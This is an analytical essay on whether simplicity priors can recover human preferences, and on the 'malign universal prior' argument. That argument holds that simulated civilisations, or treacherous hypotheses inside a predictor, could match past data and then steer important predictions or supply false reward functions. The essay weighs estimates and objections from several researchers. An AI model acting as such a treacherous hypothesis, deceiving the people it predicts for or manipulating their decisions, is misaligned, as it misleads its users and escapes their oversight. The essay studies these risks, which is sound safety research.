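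Kokotajlo also overstates his case. He calls it a fallacy to infer that the pair is more complex than the policy from the fact that it contains more information. He says that every way of generating a policy contains more information than the policy, because there are many ways to do it and one has to specify which. That is a good reply if "more information" just means that the policy leaves something open. But the inference is sound if we measure the extra information as the number of bits a computer would need to get from the policy to the biases, and a footnote by Armstrong helps to show why.

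Let A be the shortest program that generates the policy, and B the shortest that generates both the policy and the bias function. Let n be the number of programs no longer than B that generate the policy. A computer that has the policy can list these programs, so log₂ n bits are enough to pick out B. Armstrong concludes that if B is close to A in length, getting the biases from the policy takes little extra information.

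The coding theorem tells us how much. The programs that generate the policy have a total weight of at most M × 2^(−|A|), for some fixed number M. Each of the n programs has a weight of at least 2^(−|B|), so

n × 2^(−|B|) ≤ M × 2^(−|A|), and therefore log₂ n ≤ |B| − |A| + log₂ M.

If B is 3 bits longer than A and M is 4, there are at most 32 such programs, so 5 bits are enough to pick out the right one. So if the hypothesis is true, getting from Ann's policy to her biases takes only a few extra bits, plus a small overhead for telling the computer where to stop looking. If it takes thousands of extra bits, B must be almost that much longer than A, and the hypothesis is false.

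This makes the disagreement precise, but it also weakens Armstrong's evidence. The short route from policy to biases is to run every program up to a certain length and keep those that reproduce everything Ann would ever do. This procedure takes few bits to describe, but nobody could carry it out. So we should expect that people have found no simple way to extract biases from behaviour, even if the hypothesis is true. Disagreement about what counts as rational is weak evidence for the same reason, because none of the people who disagreed had the shortest program for the behaviour they were judging.

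Armstrong also suggested why the hypothesis might seem more plausible than it is. People have a *theory of mind*, an ability to work out what others think and want, which makes splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes seem simple. But the ability itself is very hard to write as code. Kokotajlo accepted this and asked again whether the split is more complex than the simplest way of producing the policy.

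Any program for Ann's policy may already include part of this complexity. The policy covers what she would reply if somebody asked whether a friend's midnight snack was a mistake, so the program must reproduce her judgements about other people. Applying those judgements to Ann herself might take only a few more bits. But her answers would vary with her mood and the wording of the question, so the program would also have to specify which answers count.

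### Two bits are not enough

Armstrong said he wasn't very worried about the three degenerate pairs, because two bits of information would rule them all out. (Two bits can distinguish four cases, enough for each of the three pairs and "none of them".) He worried instead that other pairs, almost as degenerate, would take their place. Ruling those out would require more information, and anyone who kept adding it would end up defining the intended pair by hand.

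A rough calculation supports him. Suppose we exclude the greedy pair, in which Ann always does exactly what she wants, and consider accounts in which she does so in every state but one. If there are 1,000 states, specifying the exception takes about 10 bits, so each of these accounts has about a thousandth of the greedy pair's weight. Together, the thousand accounts have about the same weight as the pair we excluded. Accounts with two exceptions come next. When the intended pair is 25 bits longer than the greedy pair, as in the original figures for Ann, up to about 17 million variants of the greedy pair could rank ahead of it.

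These variants matter much less if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true. The degenerate pairs would then be more complex than the intended pair, and Kokotajlo pointed out that the variants are more complex still. There would be little need to exclude bad accounts one at a time, a task that would be almost endless if the hypothesis were false.

### What if nothing in the generator is a reward?

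The hypothesis requires the shortest generator of Ann's policy to divide into a planner and a reward function. The commenter who made the 1/N argument would be "astonished" if people really had a reward in their heads that drove their behaviour and that they were trying to maximise. This objection is more serious than the 1/N argument because it gives a reason to think that the simplest generator is not the intended pair.

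Armstrong doesn't think the division is a natural fact about people either. He compared it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this with a "preference stance", whose purpose is to work out what people want so that someone can satisfy those wants. An account that predicts people's behaviour very well can still be useless for this purpose.

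Kokotajlo expects better theories of the brain to introduce new concepts, so that the simplest generator of someone's behaviour will have many components that aren't already sorted into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass. They could call the first group the reward and the second the planner. He thinks these debates may be impossible to settle and may depend on philosophical views about rationality, which is one of his reasons for doubting that Occam's razor is sufficient.

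We can roughly estimate how many bits this sorting takes. Suppose the shortest generator for Ann has four components: a liking for sugar, a resolution to lose weight, a habit of reaching for the tin, and a tiredness that weakens her resolution. Each might count as part of what she wants or as part of how she fails to get it. That gives 16 ways to sort them, so specifying one takes 4 bits. Twenty components can be sorted in about a million ways, so specifying one takes 20 bits. The indifferent pair needs no labels, only about 5 bits of wrapping, so with twenty components it would be 15 bits shorter than the intended pair and about 33,000 times as probable under the simplicity prior. The intended pair could close that gap only if some short rule assigned most of the labels.

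Even a perfect model of the brain would not provide that rule. In another exchange with Armstrong, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether such a model would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no unless there was also a function that mapped a snapshot of the brain to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

The true account of a person might also be longer than the simplest one that fits her behaviour. In Armstrong's chocolate example, a woman who prefers dark chocolate but always swaps her bids behaves exactly like one who prefers milk chocolate and bids honestly. The second account is shorter because it doesn't need the swap. If everything she said and did fitted both accounts, careful judges would probably choose the second one too, and the hypothesis would technically hold. But if a brain scan then revealed the swap, the judges would change their minds, while the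 shortest program for her behaviour would stay the same.

### Would a speed prior suit a finite mind?

Kokotajlo gives two reasons why a speed prior might do better than one based on program length alone. First, a human mind is finite, so a prior meant to identify its mechanisms should account for how much computation they need. Second, if only length counts, the shortest program that reproduces someone's choices might simulate an entire universe whose inhabitants write out those choices. He leaves open whether a speed prior would work.

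Armstrong replied by pointing to the paper's appendix, where Proposition 10 extends the result to measures that penalise running time. Kokotajlo agreed that the argument would apply to speed priors if it worked at all, but he thought the intended pair might not be penalised more than its rivals once running time counts.

The intended explanation could still rank first if the rival generators are short but slow. A penalty on computation time would then rank them below the intended pair, but it would not do the same to an indifferent pair built from the intended pair's own computation.

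A penalty on computation time also favours any shortcuts that Ann's brain takes. If she refuses biscuits by day out of habit, the fastest explanation of that refusal may involve no comparison of options, and so nothing that a judge would recognise as a want. The speed-prior version of the hypothesis is therefore more plausible for someone who thinks over each decision than for someone who acts mostly by routine, and most people do some of both.

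### The half-hearted donor

Kokotajlo gives an everyday example in which simplicity does seem to reveal what somebody wants. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives where people can see him, and gives to charities that achieve little. He may want the poor to be better off, with a separate explanation for each of these three facts, or he may want other people and himself to believe that he cares. Kokotajlo assumes that both theories fit the man's behaviour equally well, but the second is much simpler.

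Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 10 bits to describe the wish to help the poor, 10 more for each of the three excuses, and 20 for the wish to seem caring. A simplicity prior then favours the wish to seem caring by 20 bits, or about a million to one. Many people would reach the same conclusion, treating the need for so many excuses as evidence that the man doesn't really care. Kokotajlo says that anyone who reasons like this is using something like Occam's razor to infer preferences, but acknowledges that a single case can't show the razor is always enough.

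The case works partly because it compares only two theories, and both assume that the man pursues his goals fairly sensibly. Every departure from sensible behaviour then needs an explanation, and the theory that needs fewer explanations is more likely to be right. Without that assumption, other theories would compete with these two. The man might want to give exactly what he gives, to exactly those charities, in front of exactly those people. Or he might want everyone to think him heartless and always do the opposite of what would achieve it. Nobody would take this last theory seriously, but it is about as short as the theory about appearances, because it is just the negation of that theory.

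In practice, the two theories would probably also make different predictions at some point. A friend could tell the man about a charity that does far more good and offer to pass on a donation anonymously. If he gave generously, the theory about appearances would need its own extra assumptions to explain the donation.

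## Can the shortest program for a person's choices describe a whole simulated world?

Every degenerate pair contains a program for Ann's policy. Under a prior based on length alone, which ignores running time, the shortest such program might simulate an entire universe for billions of years and then output what somebody in it does, rather than describe Ann's cravings and resolutions directly. A *simulator hypothesis* is a program that predicts a person's behaviour by running a world whose inhabitants produce the prediction. The world could be Ann's own or a different one whose inhabitants have a reason to imitate her.

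### Defining a person by the shortest program

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered both possibilities in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which proposes a mathematical way to specify what a person would want. The proposal builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of describing a process that would work out a machine's goal, rather than writing the goal down directly. Christiano's process starts with a record of what one person sees and how they respond. The shortest program that fits the record serves as a model of the person. The machine's goal is whatever the modelled person would decide on if given an enormous amount of time to think.

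The definition is exact even if nobody ever carries this out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which fixes n although nobody can calculate it. The hope is that a capable machine could at least estimate the answer. Christiano didn't think the proposal solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

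The proposal fails if the shortest program is not a model of the person. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano had described how this could happen. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest specification of someone's behaviour may be little more than a description of the universe. Separately, other agents might learn that somebody is using a short program to define a person, and arrange for that program to print what the agents want. Changing the complexity measure might address individual hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

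### Running the universe and pointing at Ann

A program can become shorter by describing more than it needs to. For example, a program that prints every whole number up to a million is very short, whereas one that prints a thousand of those numbers picked at random has to list them. In the same way, a whole universe may have a shorter description than one planet in it.

Charlie Steiner estimated these lengths in a 2022 blog post, starting with the amount of data to explain. A person who lives for eighty years and takes in 10^7 bits a second through the senses receives about 10^16 bits. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, so describing it particle by particle would take far more bits than listing everything the person experienced. But the laws and starting conditions of the universe might fit into a few hundred bits, and running them for long enough produces the Earth.

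The program must then find Ann and read off her choices. These are very rough estimates of its parts.

| Part of the program | Rough length in bits |
|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting conditions | A few hundred |
| Ann's place and time | About 800 |
| Random outcomes | None if physics is deterministic and has a single history; otherwise perhaps 10^8 or more |
| A rule for recognising Ann's choices among the particles | A few thousand for a simple computer; perhaps 10^8 for a human being |

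The figure for place and time follows from a comment on Steiner's post. The observable universe contains about 10^185 Planck volumes, the smallest volumes that matter in current physics, so picking one out takes about 615 bits, and picking out the moment takes about 200 more. Steiner replied that this would be enough in a classical universe, but in a quantum one the program also has to specify which of the possible histories Ann lives in. He didn't know how many bits that takes, but pointed out that a few years of listening to a Geiger counter would supply 10^8 bits.

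Specifying random outcomes takes about the same number of bits whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. If chance selects a single history, the program must list the chance events that led to Ann. If every history happens, the laws generate them all without extra bits, but Ann's address must include her branch. A direct description of Ann would also need to record many of these chance events, because they shaped her memories and tastes. The universe program is therefore shorter only if generating things like nerve cells and the English language from physics saves more bits than are needed to locate her.

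This program predicts Ann's choices correctly but doesn't isolate her decision process. It contains the simulated world's laws, its starting conditions and an address that locates Ann, none of which is a planner or a reward function. A few more instructions turn its output into the indifferent pair, but the intended pair would also need labels for Ann's wants and mistakes. If a universe program is the shortest way to generate Ann's policy, the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is false unless those labels add almost nothing to the program's length.

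Christiano's proposal also faces a problem because it needs a model that can answer new questions. A program that simulates the universe can ignore its inputs, because the simulated physics that produces Ann's answers also produces the questions she heard. Given a new question, the program could continue the old history. Ann's full policy is harder to generate this way because it covers situations that never arise. The program would have to stop the simulation, change what Ann sees and restart it, which requires a rule for where Ann ends and her surroundings begin.

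### Why a detour can save length

The other kind of simulator hypothesis reaches Ann's choices indirectly, by simulating a universe that isn't hers. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses an invented programming language to show how an indirect route can make a program shorter. The language is like Python, except that the programmer must type every letter and digit ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. A 100-letter program therefore takes 1,000 letters to write. But the language also has Python's "exec" command, which runs quoted text as a program. Typing "exec" takes 40 letters, and the original 100 can then go inside quotation marks, for a total of 140.

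For nearly every task, the shortest program in the new language is therefore an ordinary Python program inside "exec". If the new language had safety checks that Python lacked, these programs would bypass them. Xu suggests that a simple universe could work like "exec". If its inhabitants simulate our universe, a program that runs their universe and reads their results might be shorter than one that runs ours and finds the right person.

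### Christiano's argument, step by step

Christiano published the full argument in a 2016 blog post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?". He and others call the universal prior *malign*, because its predictions might serve the aims of beings in another world. Some steps of the argument are much better supported than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The universal prior gives weight to programs that run whole worlds, however long they take | True by definition |
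| Some worlds with very short descriptions can carry out any computation | Proved for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule |
| Intelligent beings evolve in some of these worlds and come to control much of them | Conjecture |
| They discover that their physics is a short program, and conclude that somebody elsewhere may be using a prior that includes it | Conjecture |
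| They care enough about other worlds to try to influence that person | Conjecture about motives |
| They gain control of a place from which a short program would read its output | Disputed |
| They write the data the person has already seen, followed by a continuation that suits them | Disputed, because they must first work out what the person has seen |
| Their program has enough weight to affect the person's predictions | Rough estimates only |

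The simulated beings have to copy the existing data because any output that contradicts an observation eliminates the program. Once they have matched everything so far, they can choose what the program outputs next.

Christiano later retold the argument as a story in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critique by Michael Cohen. In the story, a very old civilisation discovers that its physics is equivalent to a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with 22 states. It has simulated huge numbers of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define simplicity. Its members see nothing natural about such machines, so they take the discovery as a clue that they may exist inside someone's calculation of a universal prior.

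Civilisations in the simulated world devote a tiny share of their resources to trying to affect the program's output. They might build enormous structures, run extreme physics experiments or make vast numbers of cameras, in the hope that one of these will work, though they never find out whether any does. Even if such a civilisation has only a 1% chance of trying, its program loses a factor of 100 in weight, which is a small penalty of about 7 bits.

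Xu uses the Game of Life to estimate how many bytes it takes to specify a simulated world. The rules take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. He uses the lowest figure because the beings in the simulated world can concentrate on people whose language makes that world short to describe. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he thinks a world with intelligent life could take anywhere from 10 to 1,000 bytes. An important decision would rest on at least a million bytes of data, so even 1,000 bytes would be small compared with the data any successful program has to account for.

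The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the weakest part of the estimate. An 8-by-8 square has 2^64 possible patterns, and nobody has shown that any of them leads to intelligent life. The rules of the Game of Life also seem less suited to evolution than our own physics. The estimate's wide range allows for some of this uncertainty, but no calculation supports its upper limit.

### How choosing a target saves bits

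Even if such a world is short, it is not obvious why it should predict Ann more cheaply than her own world does. The two programs have these parts:

Ann's world: laws and starting conditions + Ann's address.

Another world: laws and starting conditions + the place where its inhabitants write + the cost of their choosing Ann.

If the inhabitants divide their effort equally among 1,000 targets, the last item takes about 10 bits. Ann's address is probably much longer, because it has to distinguish her from everything else a program might read, including dust clouds and the insides of stars. The inhabitants would not imitate a dust cloud, because they are interested only in places where somebody is about to act on a prediction.

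Xu roughly estimates that perhaps one in a million to one in a billion universes use a version of the universal prior that favours a given civilisation. The civilisation saves 20 to 30 bits by ignoring all the others, a saving known as the *anthropic update*. If only one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest saves another 10 bits. Saving 30 to 40 bits in total raises the odds by a factor of a billion to a trillion. A program that runs Ann's world could make the same saving by searching for important decisions, but it would need code to define "important", which the civilisation doesn't need because its members already know what they care about.

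The choice of language therefore matters from the start. Defenders of the universal prior usually say that its different versions converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations make up for the prior itself being uncomputable. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these two replies are in tension. Neither reply helps choose between pairs that share a policy.

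In Steiner's estimate, the danger also depends on how common such predictions are. If only one person in the universe uses the universal prior, and only once, specifying the universe almost specifies that person, so the outsiders need few extra bits to pick out their target. If everybody uses it constantly, picking out one user takes about as many bits as finding that user by running the universe. The most exposed user would be the first one, using it for a decision with enormous consequences.

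Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a comment in which Wei Dai compares a real planet with exact copies of it built by a civilisation in another universe. Dai assumes the two universes have the same laws and about equally complex starting conditions. If each copy's address is about as long as the real planet's, a trillion copies together have about a trillion times the planet's weight.

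The rules for self-delimiting programs limit this advantage, because they cap the total weight of the addresses within any one world at 1. Adding copies therefore helps only until they use up the available addresses, after which each copy needs a longer one. If the real planet's address takes 80 bits, the copies in another equally complex world can outweigh the planet by at most 2^80 to 1, and only if they get nearly all the weight on addresses in that world. If they get a thousandth of it, the limit is about 2^70 to 1. So a world no simpler than Ann's can never gain more bits than her own world's program uses to locate her.

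### Flaming letters

Kokotajlo's version of the argument concerns preferences. He imagines a universe with fairly simple laws whose inhabitants write his policy in flaming letters. A very short program could simulate that universe until the letters appear, then copy them out.

Suppose the letters give Ann's policy. In the earlier example where the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the dieter account takes 40 bits and turning a policy into the indifferent pair takes 5. If the flaming-letters program takes 30 bits, the indifferent pair built from it takes 35. The pair is then 32 times as probable as the dieter account, so the hypothesis is false. This result would be disappointing but not dangerous, because a reward function that is always 0 gives a helper no instructions.

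The inhabitants might instead write out a planner and a reward function, which would be worse. Any reward function fits Ann's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so they could write that Ann most wants somebody to cover the Sahara with computers, and that she pursues this so badly that she only refuses biscuits by day and eats them at night. The program need not spell out this reward function, because the history of that universe determines what its inhabitants write. It may therefore be no longer than a program that copies out the policy, apart from a few extra bits if fewer civilisations choose to write such a message.

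Later observations of Ann would eventually expose a false prediction, but not a false reward function paired with a planner that makes it fit her choices. The simulated world's inhabitants could exploit this only if they knew that someone would read their letters as a planner and a reward function, and in what format.

False predictions also become useful when the observer has only a partial record of Ann's behaviour. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who use an inductor, a machine that predicts the next bits of a sequence, to forecast what somebody will say after thinking in a sealed room for a year. A program could match the whole record and then supply a message that suits somebody else. Christiano's 2012 proposal is similar, because the machine's goal depends on what the modelled person would conclude after thinking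 that nobody has observed.

### Would the outsiders' program really be competitive?

Xu argues that a deceptive program needs no extra instruction to start lying at a certain point, so deception need not make it longer than an honest one. The program contains only the laws of a world, and the lie follows from what its inhabitants want. This argument succeeds if the earlier steps do, because laws that produce such beings also produce their plans.

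Timing is another difficulty, because the simplest place to read a Game of Life world might be one cell from the first step, long before anything intelligent could control it. Xu answers that a program can start reading later without becoming much longer, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. A program that runs Ann's world must also skip a long stretch of history before it reaches her. Wyeth, who credits the AI researcher Abram Demski with noticing the issue, is less sure that sufficiently late moments can be specified briefly. A number such as 10^100 is easy to write, but the inhabitants need a short description of a moment after they have finished their preparations.

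Cohen makes the more fundamental objection that inhabitants of a simulated world can't learn which part of it the program prints. Suppose the machine that runs their world has 80 output instructions, and each can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Nothing inside the world depends on these instructions, so every combination would look the same to the inhabitants. There are 3^80 combinations, and picking the right one takes about 127 bits, however intelligent the inhabitants are. Cohen also doubts that sensible agents would put effort into guessing.

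Christiano accepts the mathematics but says it doesn't refute the story. Nearly all of those combinations print gibberish, and none reads the data from an ordinary camera, because doing so would require many more states in the machine. The program that runs our world needs some equally peculiar rule to find the camera. A civilisation that knows its own physics can prepare for many plausible rules at once, for example by controlling the most energetic events in its universe. He admits that the camera has the advantages of existing earlier in history and in a world with less going on.

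The 127 bits matter less than how they compare with the number of bits the honest program needs to find the camera. If the outsiders need 127 bits to guess the output rule and the honest program needs 500, the outsiders are still ahead. Christiano is confident that they would be ahead by a huge margin, but he supports this with examples and doesn't calculate how much weight each kind of rule receives.

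Different civilisations might also cancel out one another's influence. If a hundred civilisations in equally influential worlds each want a different outcome, none has much reason to try. Xu suggests that each could act with a probability of 1%, giving it a small chance of a large gain. In any case, each extra bit in a world's program halves that world's weight, so the simplest world may dominate the rest. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that beings in a computable world cannot compute the universal prior and so may not be able to tell how their actions would affect it.

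The error bound for the universal prior also limits how often outsiders can mislead a predictor, because it covers every error that any simulated world causes. Wyeth adds that important moments must eventually become rare, because they have short descriptions and there are only so many of those. There is therefore less reason to worry about a predictor that has already passed many such moments without interference. But outsiders who waited for the right decision might need only one error, and a reward function can be false without causing any prediction errors.

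### Attack or sound reasoning?

Wyeth used to think that the universal prior would not be at fault even if the argument succeeded. If most observers in Ann's position were in simulations, a good predictor should take that into account, and so should everyone else. On this view, the outsiders are part of the evidence about what will happen next and are not attacking the predictor.

Wyeth partly changed his mind after conversations with Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat. People know that any predictor of our universe must be a physical thing inside it, but the universal prior does not assume this. It allows the data to come from anywhere, so specifying that they come from a sensor on a robot takes many bits. A simulated world whose inhabitants care only about decision-makers can locate the data without needing most of those bits, so the prior gives it too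 much weight.

He compares this to arguing that a conscious being is so much less likely than a rock that some conscious creator must have wanted us to exist. That argument starts with unwarranted surprise at being a thinking thing. Wyeth now thinks the prior gives this sort of reasoning more weight than people should. But the other world still has to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly, have spare computing power and contain beings who care a lot about other universes. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

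David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the universal prior isn't essential to the problem. In his example, people ask an honest forecasting machine whether their president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to them. The machine calculates that easy-to-run simulations of such moments probably outnumber real ones, and that whoever runs them probably has values closer to the aliens'. It therefore predicts that the president would approve of having surrendered, because it expects the simulators to show it that outcome if it recommends surrender.

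Matolcsi's main diagnosis is that the people should not have asked for a probability alone. Suppose the decision has a 99.9% chance of taking place in a simulation, but affects a million times as much if it is real. The real case then counts about a thousand times as much in the expected value. Someone who cares about consequences should therefore act as though the situation is real, even if they believe it probably isn't.

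This is a good answer for somebody who already knows what matters, but a helper still trying to find out what Ann wants can't measure how much is at stake for her. A comment on Taylor's post describes the same circular problem, in which the correct preferences would protect the machine from outsiders, but the machine has to learn them from predictions that outsiders may have corrupted.

Taylor considers giving the predictor a separate measure of how much each part of the universe matters. Even if we repaired the universal prior to assume that the predictor is part of a physical world, aliens could build many copies of the predictor and feed them false data. They could even use real planets as zoos, which a rule against computer simulations would not exclude. The measure could give these zoos less weight than the original Earth, but its designers would need to know in advance which parts of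 the universe matter. If they wrongly valued a useless region of space, the aliens could put the zoos in charge of it. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the measure right before the predictor has learned anything about the universe.

### Does it matter if nobody can run these programs?

Steiner expected his estimates to show that the universal prior was safe, because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do the manipulating. After making the estimates, he concluded instead that anyone who used a true universal prior for an important decision could not trust it. He considered this mostly a curiosity, because no one has a machine that computes the prior, so no one is running these worlds. Practical methods that resemble the prior ignore programs they can't run, and it would be very hard to guess what the inhabitants of such worlds would do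 without running the worlds.

That is more reassuring about learning methods that have to run their hypotheses than about Christiano's 2012 proposal, in which the shortest program defines the goal whether or not anybody can run it. A machine pursuing that goal would have to reason about which program is the shortest and what it would print. When a reader suggested that an AI might guess what the outsiders want, Steiner replied that living in a simple universe doesn't give beings simple desires, and cited humans as an example. If he is right, outsiders could not easily use the definition to control the machine, but the machine would also have trouble working out its goal.

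## Does a running-time penalty exclude simulated worlds?

A universe takes far longer to run than a brain, but a running-time penalty excludes simulator hypotheses only if it is steep. Kt and Schmidhuber's prior both penalise a universe like ours by a few hundred bits, which is too little to matter, whereas KT or a hard time limit excludes it. Small worlds whose inhabitants are good at finding shortcuts are harder to exclude.

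### What a universe pays

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does. A life of 2 × 10^9 seconds, or about 63 years, then takes 2 × 10^24 operations. If each operation counts as one step, Kt makes these two charges for time:

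universe: log₂(10^120) ≈ 398.6 bits

brain: log₂(2 × 10^24) ≈ 80.7 bits

The running-time penalty is about 318 bits larger for simulating the universe than for simulating a brain. Errors in the inputs hardly change this difference. If a brain needs a hundred times as many operations as estimated, or a hundredth as many, the difference changes by less than 7 bits.

| Rule | Extra charge for the universe's running time | What would make up for it |
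|---|---|---|
| Kt | About 318 bits | A program 318 bits shorter |
| Schmidhuber's prior | About 318 bits | A program 159 bits shorter, because each bit of length counts twice |
| KT | About 10^120 bits | Nothing realistic |
| A limit of, say, 10^30 steps | Outright exclusion | Nothing |

A penalty of 318 bits, about 40 characters of ordinary text, is tiny compared with the length of a written-out description of a brain. An adult brain has something like 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so a description that used one bit for each would take 10^14 bits. On Steiner's rough figures, a program that runs the universe and finds Ann might take a few hundred million bits. The universe program would then be shorter by almost 10^14 bits, and Kt would reduce that advantage by only 318 bits.

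A direct program for Ann could grow a brain from a genome, which is about 6 × 10^9 bits uncompressed, and then add her experiences, rather than list her synapses. With good compression, it might be shorter than the universe program. Two programs built so differently probably differ in length by more than 318 bits, so the shorter one will nearly always have the lower Kt.

The figure of 318 bits also assumes a machine that performs each of Lloyd's operations in a single step. These are quantum operations, and an ordinary computer may need exponentially more steps to simulate them. Lloyd put the universe's memory at about 10^90 bits. Simulating that many quantum bits by brute force would take roughly 2^(10^90) steps, so even Kt's penalty would be about 10^90 bits. On an ordinary machine, Kt may therefore exclude our universe. It would not exclude a world with simpler physics, such as the Game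 of Life, and that world could still contain beings with an interest in Ann.

### Small worlds with clever inhabitants

Suppose such a world needs 10^40 steps for intelligent life to appear and do its work. Kt adds 133 bits for this running time, only 52 more than for a brain. The inhabitants could work out the physics of Ann's universe, look for shortcuts, and write out a fast approximation of what Ann does without running her universe.

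Wei Dai and Christiano developed this idea in the comments on Michael Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), about a design for a safe learning machine. Dai argued that if accurate physics is very slow to simulate, the penalty may instead favour the hypothesis of an alien intelligence that needs little computation, predicts people with algorithms it invented, and eventually uses a prediction to manipulate someone.

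Christiano made a related point. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to state, but a fast approximation of their consequences takes far more, N bits, because it contains many special tricks. A speed prior penalises a program that states this approximation directly for all N bits. It penalises a program that contains a capable reasoner only for the reasoner and about n bits of physics, since the reasoner works out the tricks itself.

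The table puts invented numbers on the two routes.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Steps | Kt | Schmidhuber's prior | KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approximation, written out | 10,000 | 10^6 | 10,020 | 20,020 | 1,010,000 |
| Small world whose inhabitants work it out | 700 | 10^12 | 740 | 1,440 | About 10^12 |

The small world wins easily under the first two measures and loses hopelessly under KT.

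Cohen first replied that the inhabitants are unnecessary, because a hypothesis could use their fast prediction method without simulating them. Call that method A, and the hypothesis that contains the inhabitants B. B has to simulate them, run A, and at some point output deliberately false predictions. It is therefore slower than A, and a prior that penalizes running time should give A more weight. But Dai pointed out that B can be a much shorter program. He compared it to controlling a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with some reason to go there, because a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be far longer.

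Cohen then suggested that an honest version of the reasoner should be shorter still. He argued that a program that does science and makes predictions needs less code than one that also later betrays its user. Christiano answered that almost any goal-directed reasoner could play the part of the treacherous program, in line with Xu's point that lying takes no extra code. He asked for an honest search procedure that no such reasoner would beat on both length and speed. Cohen had no complete algorithm but thought one probably exists, because many of the most powerful methods people have discovered are short.

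They also argued about how much slower B would be. Cohen was 97% confident that running a method inside a simulated world takes at least twice as long as running it directly, and 75% confident that evolving life there causes an enormous slowdown. One reply was that the inhabitants might exploit a bug in the program that simulates their physics and run code directly on the underlying machine. Another was that a hypothesis could have the most heavily used part of the calculation built in, which would save nearly all of the running time. The slowdown matters a great deal when the penalty applies to each step separately, but not much under Kt, where a twofold slowdown adds one bit to the penalty and a millionfold slowdown adds 20.

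### Can the inhabitants outthink the method that runs them?

nostalgebraist doubted that the inhabitants could compute the universal prior, and the same doubt applies to its users. Anyone the inhabitants hope to influence must therefore be using a practical substitute. It has to deliver answers in reasonable time, so it will favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe, including irrelevant galaxies, is slow. On this view, the inhabitants don't understand the universal prior well enough to exploit their influence on it, and they have no influence on something like a speed prior, even though they can understand it.

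The strength of this argument depends on how steeply the substitute penalizes running time. If it uses the same penalty as Kt, simulating the galaxies adds a few hundred bits at most, and their inhabitants may still have influence. A limit of 10^30 steps would eliminate that influence.

The inhabitants also could not simulate the user's world quickly enough to find out what the user will do. The user's method runs many programs, including the one that contains the inhabitants, so they would be simulating themselves along with much else, and the simulation would always run more slowly than the original. By the time it reached the moment when the user reads their output, that moment would be far in their own past. They could avoid this by reasoning about the user's future instead of simulating it, but they would then have to forecast events in another world over an extremely long period.

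Both problems come from nostalgebraist's more general argument that a search would be pointless if one of its candidates understood it well enough to steer it, because we could just ask that candidate. A simulator hypothesis therefore requires a gap between the computing power needed to use a prior and the computing power needed to predict the outcome well enough to manipulate it.

A critic in the comments thought such gaps are very common, since almost every problem has both slow and fast algorithms. The critic agreed that a manipulative hypothesis must use a more efficient algorithm than the inference method that contains it, and that a method that wasted no computation would be safe from such hypotheses. But the methods people actually build do waste computation. Suppose a government consults ten experts. One of them can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without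 building a replica of the government complete with ten experts. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same, so the first expert succeeds only by being better at it.

Levin's search, for example, gives a 100-bit program only about one step in 10^30, so the search as a whole does about 10^30 times as much computing as the world inside that program. It spends most of this on programs that the evidence will eliminate. The world's inhabitants can skip that work if they know which rival hypotheses will survive and roughly what those will predict, which they might learn through ordinary science. So the critic's condition is easy to meet when the method searches blindly through programs, but gets harder to meet as the method becomes more efficient.

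It is unclear whether a rough understanding would be enough. nostalgebraist compares this to air flowing past a wing. A theory that ignores the thin layer of air clinging to the surface gets the overall flow badly wrong, however thin the layer is. Similarly, a prior may contain worlds whose inhabitants approximate the prior, and those approximations may contain worlds with cruder approximations, so small errors might change the result completely. The critic answered that chess programs handle a similar regress by assuming random moves beyond a certain depth, and still play well. But the inhabitants have to write the right bits, not just find a good move as a chess program does.

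A third participant suspected that the inhabitants could send only noise. If they could foresee a prediction of their actions, they could do the opposite, and the usual mathematical solution to that paradox is to make the prediction random. The critic replied that if consistency narrows 2^100 possible actions to two, the prediction still conveys 99 bits. Neither had a formal model, and both said that one would help.

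### A theorem that charges for memory

Cohen's design comes with a theorem about which hypotheses a learner will eventually favour. The learning machine sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the machine tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. It cannot affect the outside world until that reward is final, so power outside the room would not increase its reward.

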